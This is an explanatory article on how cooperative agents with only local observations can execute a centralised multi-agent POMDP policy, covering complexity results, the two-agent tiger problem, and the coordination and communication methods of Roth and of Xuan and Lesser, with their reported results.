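# Executing a centralised joint policy with agents that observe only locally

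## The models and the assumptions behind a centralised policy

In planning research, a cooperative team is a group of agents (robots, sensors, network routers, pieces of software) that earn one shared reward. Each member usually sees only part of the world and may have no easy way of telling the others what it has seen. The planner must decide beforehand what each member should do in every situation that may arise. Applications include Mars rovers, surveillance sensors, packet routing and rescue teams (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011, *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*). According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024), the idea of planning for the whole team and then giving each member its part dates back to work on team decisions that began in the 1950s.

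A planner can simplify the problem by assuming that every agent will see every observation and know every action. Solving this easier problem produces a centralised joint policy, a rule that takes the team's pooled knowledge as input and returns an action for each member. At run time, however, no agent has the pooled knowledge that the policy needs.

Constant communication would give each agent the shared information that a centralised policy needs, but messages can arrive late and overload the agents. *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (Roth, 2007) draws on experience with a robot soccer team of four-legged Sony robots that won its RoboCup league in 2002. At first, each robot broadcast its whole model of the field with every update, up to 20 times a second. Messages took half a second to arrive on average, and sometimes five seconds. The traffic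 also overloaded the robots' message buffers, which slowed the robots and occasionally crashed them. The team eventually switched to sending positions twice a second, and the ball's location only when a robot had seen it.

### One agent that cannot see the state

The basic model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a single agent acts in a world whose state $s$ it cannot see. When the agent takes action $a$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid a,s')$ and a reward $R(s,a)$. The agent tries to maximise expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or over an unlimited number of steps, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

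The agent's whole past matters only through its belief, a probability distribution $b$ over states. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a,s')\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor in front weights that probability by how likely the observation is in the new state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent can then discard its history without loss, so a policy can map beliefs to actions.

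Solvers often store such a policy as a set of alpha vectors. Each vector belongs to one plan and lists that plan's value in each state. The dot product of the vector and the agent's belief gives the plan's expected value. For example, a plan worth 10 in one state and −2 in the other is worth 4 to an agent that thinks the two equally likely. At run time the agent computes the dot product of its belief with every vector and takes the action attached to the vector with the highest result. Each action therefore covers a region of the belief space, and every belief in that region leads to the same action. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024) use this geometry in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*. Several methods for local execution depend on the fact that two somewhat different beliefs can lead to the same action.

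### A team of agents

With several agents, $a$ becomes a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$ and $o$ a joint observation $\mathbf{o} = (o_1,\dots,o_n)$. Transitions, observations and the shared reward depend on the joint action. In a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, agent $i$ sees only its own action $a_i$ and observation $o_i$. A solution is a set of local policies, one per agent, each mapping that agent's history of actions and observations to its next action.

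The multiagent POMDP, or MPOMDP, has exactly the same ingredients. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that only the policy differs: it maps the joint history of the whole team to a joint action. An MPOMDP is therefore an ordinary POMDP whose single "agent" happens to have many sensors and many hands, and any POMDP solver will do. Its belief is the joint belief, with the update

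$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(\mathbf{o}_{t+1} \mid \mathbf{a}_t,s')\,\sum_s T(s,\mathbf{a}_t,s')\,b_t(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(\mathbf{o}_{t+1} \mid \mathbf{a}_t,s'')\,\sum_s T(s,\mathbf{a}_t,s'')\,b_t(s)}$$

Both $\mathbf{a}_t$ and $\mathbf{o}_{t+1}$ appear in it in full. An agent that lacks any component of either cannot carry out the update.

Agents may be unable to identify the state even from their pooled observations, as when four soccer robots share what they see but all have noisy cameras. If the pooled observations always identify the state, the model is a Dec-MDP. If each agent can identify the state from its own observations, the model is a multiagent MDP, the fully observed team problem. A policy for a multiagent MDP maps states to joint actions, so each agent can look up the joint action for the current state and perform its own part.

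In a Dec-POMDP, an agent's local belief is the distribution over states given only what that agent knows. A candidate joint belief is a joint belief the team could hold, as far as that agent can tell. Common information is what all the agents know and know that the others know, such as the starting belief, the policy and anything an agent has broadcast.

### Why plan centrally at all

Centralised policies are attractive for computational reasons. In work that first appeared in 2000, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least a given total reward within a given horizon is NEXP-complete. This holds for two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a machine able to guess answers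 can solve in exponential time. For a POMDP, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For a fully observed MDP, it is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The environment picks two squares of a grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team avoids a penalty only if the tiles are identical when the squares are the same and compatible when the squares are neighbours. The problem is hard because neither agent knows which square the other has. They can be certain of avoiding the penalty only if both policies encode the same complete tiling of a grid that may be exponentially larger than its description. If the agents could compare squares, they would only have to look up one permitted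 pair.

It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for Dec-POMDPs, and exact methods most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for POMDPs. Roth makes the stronger claim that NEXP is provably more complex than PSPACE, but the proof by Bernstein and colleagues does not establish that.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011) added messages to the model in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002. They showed that when messages are free, instant and reliable, no communication policy beats sending every observation at every step. An agent that has everyone's observations can work out what the team would have said and done under any other policy, and do the same. Full sharing turns the team problem into a single-agent POMDP over joint actions and joint observations, which reduces the complexity of finding an optimal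 policy to PSPACE-complete.

| Communication | Each agent can identify the state | Only the pooled observations identify the state | Even the pooled observations leave doubt | No agent observes anything useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Possible, may carry a cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

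In the middle row, messages can carry a penalty, so the planner has to decide when to send them. The problem is then, in general, as hard as with no messages.

The centralised problem is easier even though it has more possible policies for the same team. Amato offers a count of policies as an intuition for the gap between the models, but that count does not explain why the centralised problem is easier. For example, if two agents each have three actions and two observations over four steps, each agent has 15 possible observation histories and hence $3^{15}$ local policies, so the pair has $3^{30}$, about $2 \times 10^{14}$. The centralised version has nine joint actions and 85 joint histories, hence $9^{85}$ policies, about $10^{81}$.

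The centralised planner can work backwards from the last step and find the best joint action at each joint belief separately, because the future depends only on the next joint belief. In the Dec-POMDP, no action can be chosen separately, because agent 1 must take the same action after a given local history whatever history agent 2 has had, and the value of that action depends on what agent 2 does after each of its possible histories.

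PSPACE-complete problems are still hard, and the sets of joint actions and joint observations grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the value a solver computes for an MPOMDP is an upper bound on the value of any decentralised policy, so a high centralised value does not guarantee that the agents will do as well when they run the policy with less information.

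### What exact execution requires

Under some conditions separate agents can follow a centralised joint policy exactly, with no controller in the middle:

- All agents start from the same joint belief $b_0$, and know that they do.
- They share one model of how the world moves and how observations arise. Pynadath and Tambe assume this as common knowledge: every agent believes the model, believes that the others believe it, and so on.
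- They hold the same policy $\pi$, and it is deterministic, with an agreed way to break ties.
- After every step, each agent learns the full joint observation.

The agents need to send one another only their observations, even though the belief update also uses the joint action. Roth explains why by induction. At the start every agent holds $b_0$, so every agent computes the same $\mathbf{a}_0 = \pi(b_0)$, performs its own component and already knows the others' components. If all agents hold the same $b_t$ at step $t$, they all compute the same $\mathbf{a}_t = \pi(b_t)$, act, and exchange observations. Each then applies the same update to $b_t$, $\mathbf{a}_t$ and $\mathbf{o}_{t+1}$, and arrives at the same $b_{t+1}$.

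The induction relies on every agent choosing the action the policy prescribes. Uncertain action outcomes do not break it, because $T$ already covers them. But it breaks if an agent departs from the policy without telling its teammates, because they will keep updating with an action that the agent never took.

Without the condition about ties, a team can fail even when every agent sees the full state. Roth gives an example, taken from Boutilier, in which two agents reach a state where they earn a reward if both choose action $a$ or both choose action $b$, and are penalised if they differ. Both ways of agreeing are optimal, so if each agent solves the problem separately, one may choose $a$ and the other $b$. The same can happen when two alpha vectors have equal value at the current belief. Solving the problem once and giving every agent the same policy prevents them from using different solutions,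 and a fixed order over joint actions breaks any ties left in that policy.

The condition that usually fails is that each agent knows the joint observation. If the agents do not share their observations, they can still execute the first joint action correctly, because it depends only on $b_0$. Afterwards, agent 1 knows $\mathbf{a}_0$ and its own observation but not agent 2's, so it cannot compute the joint belief. It can only list candidate beliefs, one for each observation agent 2 may have had.

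If the agents act on their private observations, agent 2's next action depends on an observation that agent 1 never received. Agent 1 then knows neither the joint observation nor the joint action, the two inputs to the belief update. If it knows agent 2's decision rule, it can work out which action each possible observation would have led to, but not which observation agent 2 received. If it treats a guess as certain, its belief starts to drift away from agent 2's, and later guesses build on the earlier ones.

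Asmar and Kochenderfer calculate how fast the list of beliefs that a teammate may hold grows. While past actions are known, the list grows at each step by a factor equal to the number of observations that teammate can receive. When the actions are unknown and the agent has to allow for all of them, this factor is multiplied by the number of possible actions. For two agents with three actions and two observations each, the factor is six instead of two, so after five steps the list can contain up to 7,776 beliefs instead of 32.

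### The two-agent tiger problem

Much of the research on this question uses one small test problem. Two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. The tiger is equally likely to start behind either door. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door, or listens. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears it on the left or the right. In Roth's version, each agent hears correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the other. When either agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a random door, and what the agents hear at that step is uninformative.

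| Joint action | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The rewards make agreement valuable for its own sake. Facing the tiger together costs half as much as opening one door each.

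Suppose both agents listen once and both hear the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update only has to weigh the two states by how well they explain the pair of sounds:

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.245}{0.290} \approx 0.845$$

If the agents hear different sides, the evidence cancels and the joint belief stays at 0.5.

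With one step left, the alpha vectors are the rewards in the two states. With the state "tiger on the left" first, the vector for opening the right door together is (20, −50), and the vector for listening together is (−2, −2). At a joint belief of 0.845 that the tiger is on the left, opening has an expected reward of about 9.1 and listening −2, so the agents should open. At 0.5, opening has an expected reward of −15, so they should listen. Roth's policy for an unlimited horizon, with a discount factor of 0.9, follows the same pattern, and one matching pair of sounds is enough for a centralised team to open a door.

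If the agents don't share observations, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left has a local belief of 0.7 that it is there. The joint belief is 0.845 if its teammate heard the same, which has probability 0.58, and 0.5 otherwise. The local belief is the probability-weighted average of these two values, and the joint belief is never 0.7 at this step. The centralised policy gives the right joint action for either joint belief, but the agent does not know which one applies. If both agents act only on what they heard themselves, they may open different doors.

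Roth deliberately set the accuracy to 0.7. Nair and colleagues, who devised the multiagent version in 2003, used another observation model. Roth changed it so that one matching pair would lead a centralised team to open a door, while one sound heard by one agent would not justify a message. This setting was chosen to make shared information matter, and the scores depend on it. At an accuracy of 0.85, for instance, the same matching pair would give a joint belief of 0.970, and opening the door would have an immediate expected reward of about 17.9 instead of 9.1. Results on "the tiger problem" with a different accuracy therefore cannot be compared with Roth's. Roth's own three-agent version lowers the accuracy to 0.65.

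## Acting on local observations alone

The simplest way to run a centralised joint policy without messages is for each agent to use its own belief in place of the joint belief. The agent updates this belief from its own observations, looks up the joint action that the policy assigns to it, performs its own component and assumes that its teammates perform theirs. Because the agents apply the same policy to different beliefs, they may select different joint actions, and the components they perform may be poorly coordinated.

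### Coordination errors in the tiger problem

Roth defines a coordination error as a joint action that at least one agent would want to change if it knew what its teammates were about to do. The agent would learn only their actions and keep its own information about the state, so a well-coordinated joint action can still turn out badly.

Suppose that both agents in the tiger problem have listened twice. Agent 1 heard the tiger on the left both times, so its local belief that the tiger is there is 0.845, and at that belief the policy has both agents open the right door. Agent 2 heard one sound from each side. Its belief is back at 0.5, where the policy has both agents listen. Roth gives the expected value of several joint actions at agent 1's belief, including discounted future rewards:

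| Joint action | Expected value if the tiger is on the left with probability 0.845 |
|---|---|
| Both listen | 20.13 |
| One opens the right door, the other listens | 8.33 |
| Both open the left door | −22.70 |
| They open different doors | −83.62 |

If agent 1 learned that agent 2 was going to listen, it would listen too. If it learned that agent 2 was going to open the left door, it would open that door too, even though it thinks the tiger is probably behind it. Under Roth's definition, it is a coordination error for one agent to open the treasure's door alone, but not for both to open the tiger's door together.

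The values for opening doors come from a short calculation. Any opened door resets the problem, and a fresh start is worth about 18.2, or 16.4 after one step of discounting. Opening different doors costs 100 at once, which gives −83.6. If only agent 1 opens the right door, the immediate expected reward is $0.845 \times 9 - 0.155 \times 101 \approx -8.1$, which gives 8.3. Opening the right door together, as agent 1 intended, would be worth about 25.5. (The same method gives about 23.3 for listening, somewhat more than Roth's 20.13, but the order of the options stays the same.)

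Such mismatches would be common. After one sound, an agent's belief is 0.7 or 0.3, where listening is still the better choice, so both agents listen again. After the second sound, an agent opens a door only if its two sounds agree. If each sound is correct 70% of the time, both agents open the treasure's door in 24% of cases, both listen in 18%, and both open the tiger's door in 1%. In the remaining 58%, they make a coordination error. Usually one agent opens a door while the other listens, but in 9% of all cases they open different doors. The expected reward for this step is about −8.7, compared with −2 if both had listened again.

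The error also distorts the beliefs the agents carry forward. Suppose agent 1 opens the right door while agent 2 listens. The problem resets, and the sound agent 2 hears then carries no information. But agent 2 assumes that both agents listened, so it treats the sound as evidence and moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3. If the next sound agrees with the first, its belief reaches 0.845 or 0.155 and it opens a door, although it has heard only one informative sound since the reset. Agent 1 assumes that both agents opened the door and returns its belief to 0.5, which happens to be correct.

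### Measured results for independent agents

Asmar and Kochenderfer measured what happens when agents choose joint actions separately. For each agent, they solved a planning problem in which that agent receives only its own observations but controls the whole team. In their "Independent" baseline, each agent follows the policy from its own problem, carries out its own part of the joint action and ignores messages. In "MPOMDP-I", one agent follows its policy and the others take the actions it assigns them.

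Neither baseline uses the full joint policy, which relies on every agent's observations. "Independent" therefore does not directly test the method described above. Its agents also wrongly assume that they control the whole team, but their policies are designed for the amount of information they will receive. "MPOMDP-I" also needs a way to deliver the commands, so a team without any communication could not run it.

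Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated each case 2,000 times. Most runs lasted 50 steps, with a discount factor of 0.9. Their tiger problem follows the version by Nair and colleagues, so its scores cannot be compared with Roth's. The other tasks include sharing a radio channel, meeting on a grid, pushing boxes and sampling sites with Mars rovers. Higher scores are better in every task.

| Problem | Agents | All observations shared | One agent commands all | Independent |
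|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 59.5 | 34.3 | −68.1 |
| Dec-Tiger | 3 | 108.5 | 82.1 | −95.5 |
| Dec-Tiger | 4 | 153.0 | 121.3 | −121.4 |
| Broadcast channel | 2 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Meet 2×2 | 2 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Meet 3×3 | 2 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Meet 3×3, any cell | 2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Meet 3×3, any cell | 3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 222.9 | 199.6 | 163.6 |
| Wireless network | 2 | −152.8 | −152.8 | −219.8 |
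| Mars Rover | 2 | 29.0 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Mars Rover, random start | 2 | 23.9 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| Mars Rover, random start | 3 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 16.6 |

In the two-agent tiger problem, independent agents do worse than a team that never opens a door. At the usual penalty of 2 per step, listening for all 50 steps would give a total of about −20. Adding agents lowers the independent team's score, while a team that shares its observations gains from each extra member. Missing information cannot fully explain the independent agents' poor results, because the best published decentralised policy that Asmar and Kochenderfer cite scores 13.5 without messages. Its agents also see only their own observations, but their policies account for the others doing the same.

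The commander's scores help to show how much of a team's loss comes from missing information and how much from agents failing to agree. In the wireless problem, a commander with one agent's observations does as well as a team that pools all its observations, so the extra observations add nothing. Independent agents score 67 points less. In the two-agent tiger problem, going from shared observations to one commander lowers the score by about 25 points, and letting both agents decide separately lowers it by another 102.

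This separation is only approximate, because an independent team uses every agent's observations and a commander uses only its own. In the original Mars Rover problem, independent agents beat the commander by 26.0 to 24.4, and three agents that may meet in any cell of a 3×3 grid beat it by 1.7 to 1.0. Both differences are larger than the reported margins of error, possibly because a commander has to steer its teammates without seeing where they are, whereas an independent agent can respond to its own position. This cannot fully explain the results, since the commander does better in both rover problems with a random start. In the original two-agent 3×3 problem, the two methods perform about equally, at 3.7 and 3.6, each with a margin of error of 0.1.

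Asmar and Kochenderfer also found that a single commander often performed nearly as well as full sharing in the original benchmark problems, whose designers had not considered communication. They therefore made several of the problems harder, so that the agents would gain more from combining what they knew. These changes include the random starts and the option to meet in any cell.

### Acting without a message when the choice is clear

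An agent can avoid these errors by acting on its own only when its uncertainty doesn't affect its action. *Multi-Agent Policies* (Xuan and Lesser, 2001) uses this idea to turn a centralised policy into separate policies for the agents, in teams whose pooled observations identify the state. Each agent keeps a set of the states it considers possible, without probabilities, and looks up the joint action for each. If its own part is the same in all of these joint actions, it performs that part without sending a message. Otherwise it starts a synchronisation, in which all the agents share what they know and learn the state.

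The other agents' actions may differ from state to state. For example, if the policy prescribes (north, east) in one possible state and (north, south) in another, agent 1 can go north without knowing what agent 2 will do.

A team that follows this rule performs exactly the joint action that the centralised policy prescribes. Let $s$ be the true state, $\pi(s) = (\pi_1(s),\dots,\pi_n(s))$ the prescribed joint action, and $K_i$ the set of states that agent $i$ considers possible. Suppose that $s$ is in every agent's set, and that $\pi_i$ has the same value for all states in $K_i$. Agent $i$ performs the action with that value. Since $s$ is one of the states in $K_i$, this action must be $\pi_i(s)$. The same holds for every agent, so together they perform

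$$(\pi_1(s),\dots,\pi_n(s)) = \pi(s).$$

The sets $K_1,\dots,K_n$ do not have to be equal, and no agent has to know the state.

The true state stays in every agent's set from one step to the next. All the agents know the starting state, so each set begins with that state alone. After acting, agent $i$ takes each state in its old set and lists every state that could follow it under the joint action that the policy prescribes for it. For the true state, this is the joint action that the team has just performed, so the list includes the true next state. The agent then removes the states that conflict with its own observation. The true next state cannot conflict with that observation, so it stays in the set.

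If the agents synchronise, each agent's set of possible states shrinks to the true state. If nobody sends a message, an agent can remove the states in which a teammate would have sent one. This never removes the true state, because everyone stayed silent in it. By induction, the true state remains in every agent's set.

This argument depends on several conditions:

- The model must list every outcome that can occur, however unlikely. An agent that drops improbable states to save memory may drop the true one.
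- Messages must arrive. An agent that mistakes a lost message for silence may remove the true state.
- The agents must know one another's rule for sending messages if they want to draw conclusions from silence.
- As with full sharing, all agents must use the same deterministic policy and break ties in the same way.

Passing the agreement test is also necessary for a silent agent to be certain it is following the policy. If the policy prescribes different actions for that agent in two states that are still possible, any action it picks will be wrong in at least one of them.

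### Using silence to save messages

Agents can save further messages by choosing which of them will communicate. *Decomposing Centralized Multiagent Policies* (Xuan and Lesser, 2007) illustrates this with two agents, X and Y, that each have three possible local histories. Each cell of the following table shows X's prescribed action, then Y's.

| | Y has history 1 | Y has history 2 | Y has history 3 |
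|---|---|---|---|
| X has history 1 | a, b | a, b | a, b′ |
| X has history 2 | a, b | a, b | a, b′ |
| X has history 3 | a′, b | a′, b | a″, b″ |

X with history 3 does not know whether to perform a′ or a″, and Y with history 3 does not know whether to perform b′ or b″. Under the simplest rule, which Xuan and Lesser call the default strategy, either agent starts a synchronisation when it has history 3, so the team synchronises in five of the nine cells. But only X needs to do this, which reduces the number of cells to three. If Y has history 3 and receives no message, it knows that X has history 1 or 2 and can safely perform b′.

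Choosing the fewest such messages is a constraint satisfaction problem, and these are often NP-hard, so Xuan and Lesser use a hill-climbing search. It repeatedly selects the history whose announcement would remove the most ambiguity, and stops when every silent agent has only one possible action. Every agent can run this search itself because it uses only common information, which Xuan and Lesser describe as the view of an imaginary monitor who hears every message but sees none of the agents' private outcomes.

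In one test, two agents start in opposite corners of a 4×4 grid and have four steps to meet. Each agent sees only its own position, and a move succeeds with probability 0.92. The centralised policy directs both agents towards a cell near the midpoint. After the first step, agent X is in the intended cell with probability 0.92, and its next move from there is down regardless of Y's position. If X is in any other cell, its next move depends on Y's position, so X has to synchronise. Y's next move is up in all nine possible states, so Y does not need to synchronise.

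Xuan and Lesser also tried replacing messages with guesses. When an agent can't tell which action the policy assigns it, it adds up the probabilities of the states in which the policy assigns each action, and performs the action with the highest total.

| Rule for the agents | Expected value | Expected number of synchronisations |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronise after every step | 91.52 | 2.34 |
| Synchronise only when an agent's own action is unclear | 91.52 | 1.41 |
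| Guess in the first two stages, then synchronise when unclear | 90.31 | 0.35 |
| Guess throughout | 85.59 | 0 |

The agreement test removed about 40% of the synchronisations and left the expected value unchanged. Guessing throughout lowered the value by about 6%, a smaller loss than in the tiger problem, because a wrong move in the grid usually wastes time, whereas a mismatch at the tiger's doors brings a large penalty. Guessing only in the first stage raised the value slightly, from 91.5202 to 91.5218. This was possible because the centralised policy was a simple rule of thumb and not optimal, so following it exactly was not always best.

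In their 2001 report, Xuan and Lesser tested the method on a scheduling problem in which two agents had four tasks each, with uncertain outcomes and a shared deadline. The optimal centralised policy had an expected value of 7.27 and needed 5.54 synchronisations on average. The default strategy needed 1.07, and the best policy that still followed the centralised one exactly needed 0.996.

Xuan and Lesser were able to remove the remaining messages by accepting a lower value. Their best policy with no communication was worth 6.23, while an existing heuristic planner achieved 6.95 with an average of only 0.1 messages. They concluded that their method could not replace traditional multiagent planning in general.

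The test saves much less in the tiger problem. The sounds the agents hear do not identify the state even when pooled, so an agent has to check candidate joint beliefs instead of possible states. The proof still holds as long as the true joint belief is always among the candidates. After the first listen, each agent has two candidates. The joint policy is to open a door under one and to listen under the other, so the test fails whichever side the agent heard.

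If the agents then share their sounds and the sounds differ, the joint belief is 0.5 and the same difficulty arises after the next listen. The agents can skip a message only after opening a door, when every candidate belief is 0.5. To execute the joint policy exactly, they must therefore communicate after every listen.

### Individual policies that ignore irrelevant teammates

Xuan and Lesser's test compares an agent's action with a single prescribed joint action, although several joint actions may be equally good. Roth's method, individual factored policies, uses these ties to find more situations in which an agent can act alone. It applies to problems in which the state consists of separate features, such as the agents' coordinates, and each feature is observed without noise by at least one agent.

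Roth stores the centralised policy as a decision tree. Each branching point tests one feature, and each leaf holds the best joint actions for the states that lead to it. An algorithm then converts this tree into a separate one for each agent:

1. It keeps all joint actions whose values are tied, or differ by less than a chosen margin, instead of picking one.
2. It moves the features that the agent can see to the top of the tree.
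3. At each leaf it looks for actions that are safe whatever the teammates choose. An individual action qualifies if its combination with every choice the teammates might make at that leaf is also among the best joint actions.
4. If a leaf has no such action, it picks one joint action by an order fixed in advance for the whole team, and keeps the agent's component.
5. It removes a branching point when the same individual action is acceptable on all its branches.

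For instance, if both agents are in the same corner of a grid and the goal is to the south-east, each can freely choose to go east or south, because all four combinations are equally good. But if the only good combinations are (a, x) and (b, y), neither agent has a safe action, because a fails with y and b fails with x. Both agents then use the fixed order to choose the same pair. Roth shows that without this step, the simplified trees can make one agent always perform A and the other always perform X, even in states where that pair is wrong.

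An agent acts by following its tree from the top. If it reaches an action after testing only features it can see, it performs the action without communicating. If it reaches a feature it cannot see, it asks a teammate who can. The tree therefore determines what the agent must ask and whom, so teammates do not have to exchange everything they know. With exact ties, Roth's algorithm guarantees the same expected reward as the joint policy under full communication. A wider margin for ties can give the agents more independence, but it lowers the expected reward.

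Roth tested the method on a meeting problem in which two agents go to a known goal cell in a 3×3 grid and then signal together. The reward is 20 for signalling together at the goal, −50 for signalling from the wrong place, and −100 for failing to signal together. Each step also carries a penalty of 1. An agent can see only its own position, which is enough until it reaches the goal. It then has to find out whether its teammate has arrived.

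In the second problem, two taxis carry passengers between four stands. Each taxi knows its own position and its passenger's destination, and sees whether passengers are waiting at two of the stands. A taxi with a passenger can drive to the destination without consulting the other taxi. An empty taxi may need information from the other taxi, because the team earns most when each taxi picks up the passengers closest to it. Roth simplified the problem because the original version, on a 5×5 grid, has 640,000 states and was too large to solve.

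The following averages come from 10,000 trials per method. Each taxi trial lasted 20 steps.

| Method | Meeting: reward | Meeting: messages | Meeting: features sent | Taxis: reward | Taxis: messages | Taxis: features sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tree, everyone broadcasts at each step | 13.23 | 6.96 | 13.92 | 67.46 | 40.0 | 200.0 |
| Joint tree, agents send features as the tree requires them | 13.23 | 11.21 | 11.21 | 67.46 | 147.22 | 147.22 |
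| Individual trees, agents ask for one feature at a time | 13.24 | 6.30 | 6.30 | 67.46 | 79.32 | 79.32 |
| Individual trees, agents ask for all potentially useful features at once | 13.23 | 3.25 | 6.50 | 67.46 | 23.29 | 109.29 |

The rewards are practically identical within each problem. Individual trees reduce the number of features sent by 44% in the meeting problem and 46% in the taxi problem, compared with a joint tree whose features the agents send one by one. Asking for several features at once takes fewer messages, but some of the answers turn out to be unnecessary. Which version is better depends on whether the team needs to limit the number of messages or the amount of data.

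The relative saving in the meeting problem grew with the size of the grid, because the agents spent more of their time travelling and less at the goal. The individual trees also stayed small as the team grew. On the 3×3 grid, going from two agents to five raised the number of states from 82 to 59,050, but each agent's tree grew only from 9 leaves to 21. Individual trees are not always this compact. In the taxi problem, the joint tree had 3,044 leaves and the first taxi's had 922, but the second taxi's had 4,154. The second taxi has more to take into account because the first always succeeds when both try to pick up a passenger at the same stand.

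Roth's agents also ask more often than they need to, because they do not remember earlier answers. In the meeting problem, an agent waiting at the goal asks for its teammate's position at every step, even if the last answer showed that the teammate was too far away to have arrived. Xuan and Lesser's agents could rule out an immediate arrival, because they keep track of which states can follow from the last synchronisation. Roth's method also has no way to determine whether a question's benefit justifies the communication it requires, so an agent asks whenever its tree contains a feature it cannot see.

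The method does not apply to the tiger problem because every agent observes the tiger's position with noise, so none could tell a teammate for certain where the tiger is. For such problems, Roth uses a more restrictive approach that requires agents to ignore their private observations until they have shared them with the whole team.

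## Acting on the beliefs every agent can compute

Agents that apply a centralised policy to their own observations make coordination errors because each acts on information that its teammates lack. In *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*, Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005) prevent these errors by requiring agents to choose actions using only common information. All agents then make the same calculation from the same inputs, so they choose the same joint action. Roth's thesis develops the method further and calls it ACE-PJB (Avoiding Coordination Errors by reasoning over Possible Joint Beliefs).

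The prohibition also makes beliefs easier to track. The belief update takes two inputs, the joint action and the joint observation. Every agent now knows the joint action, because every agent computed it. An agent does not know the joint observation, but it can list all the possible values.

### The tree of possible joint beliefs

Each agent stores this list as a tree. The root is the starting belief $b_0$, with probability 1. Every leaf holds a possible history of joint observations, the joint belief $b$ that follows from it, and the probability $p$ that the team has had that history. After the team performs joint action $\mathbf{a}$, the agent replaces each leaf with one new leaf for every joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ that could follow. The new leaf's belief comes from the usual Bayesian update, and its probability is

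$$p' = p \times \Pr(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, b).$$

In the two-agent tiger problem, the tree starts with a single leaf at a belief of 0.5, and the policy has both agents listen. Two sounds per agent give four leaves:

| Agent 1 hears the tiger | Agent 2 hears the tiger | Probability | Joint belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.29 | 0.845 |
| Left | Right | 0.21 | 0.5 |
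| Right | Left | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Right | Right | 0.29 | 0.155 |

The probability of the first leaf is $0.5 \times 0.7^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.29$. Matching sounds are more likely than conflicting ones because both agents listen to the same tiger.

Both agents hold this table, whatever they heard. If agent 1 heard the tiger on the left, it knows the last two rows are false. But it keeps them because agent 2 does not know what agent 1 heard, and the agents can be sure of agreeing only if they work from the same table. After a second listen, the tree has 16 leaves.

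### Choosing one action from many candidates

The agents still need a rule that turns the whole set of candidate beliefs into one joint action. Any deterministic rule prevents coordination errors, so the choice of rule affects only how good the agreed action is.

The agents could average the candidate joint beliefs, weighted by probability, and look up the average in the centralised policy. Roth gives an example where this fails. There are two states, and the best joint action is (A, A) when the probability of state 1 is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and (B, B) in between. The team starts with a probability of 0.5, and after one step the joint belief is either 0.1 or 0.9. The policy prescribes (A, A) in both cases, but the average is still 0.5, so the agents choose (B, B).

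(A, A) can be best at both ends but not in the middle when its value depends on what the team does afterwards. Suppose that (B, B) earns 7.5 in either state, while (A, A) earns nothing immediately but lets the team guess the state at the next step, for a reward of 10 if it is right. Ignoring discounting, (A, A) is worth 9 at a belief of 0.1 or 0.9. If the agents share their observations before they guess, choosing (B, B) lowers their expected reward by 1.5. But if they never share them, they have to guess from a belief of 0.5, so (A, A) is worth only 5 and averaging led them to the right action. Roth's example is therefore evidence against averaging only for teams that will communicate later.

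The average is the belief of an outsider who knows the team's actions and messages but none of its unshared observations. If the team will never share anything, the agents need only this belief to find the best fixed sequence of actions.

Roth lists several other rules. The agents can act on the most likely candidate. They can let each candidate vote for the action the policy assigns it, with its probability as the weight, as Simmons and Koenig did for robot navigation in 1995. A cautious team can choose the action with the best result in its least favourable candidate. Roth's own choice, Q-POMDP, maximises expected value over all the candidates. Applied to the four leaves above, the rules give these results:

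| Rule | Joint action after one listen |
|---|---|
| Average belief | Listen |
| Most likely belief | Open a door, or listen if the agents merge equal beliefs |
| Weighted vote | Listen, by 0.42 to 0.29 for each door |
| Best worst case | Listen |
| Q-POMDP | Listen |

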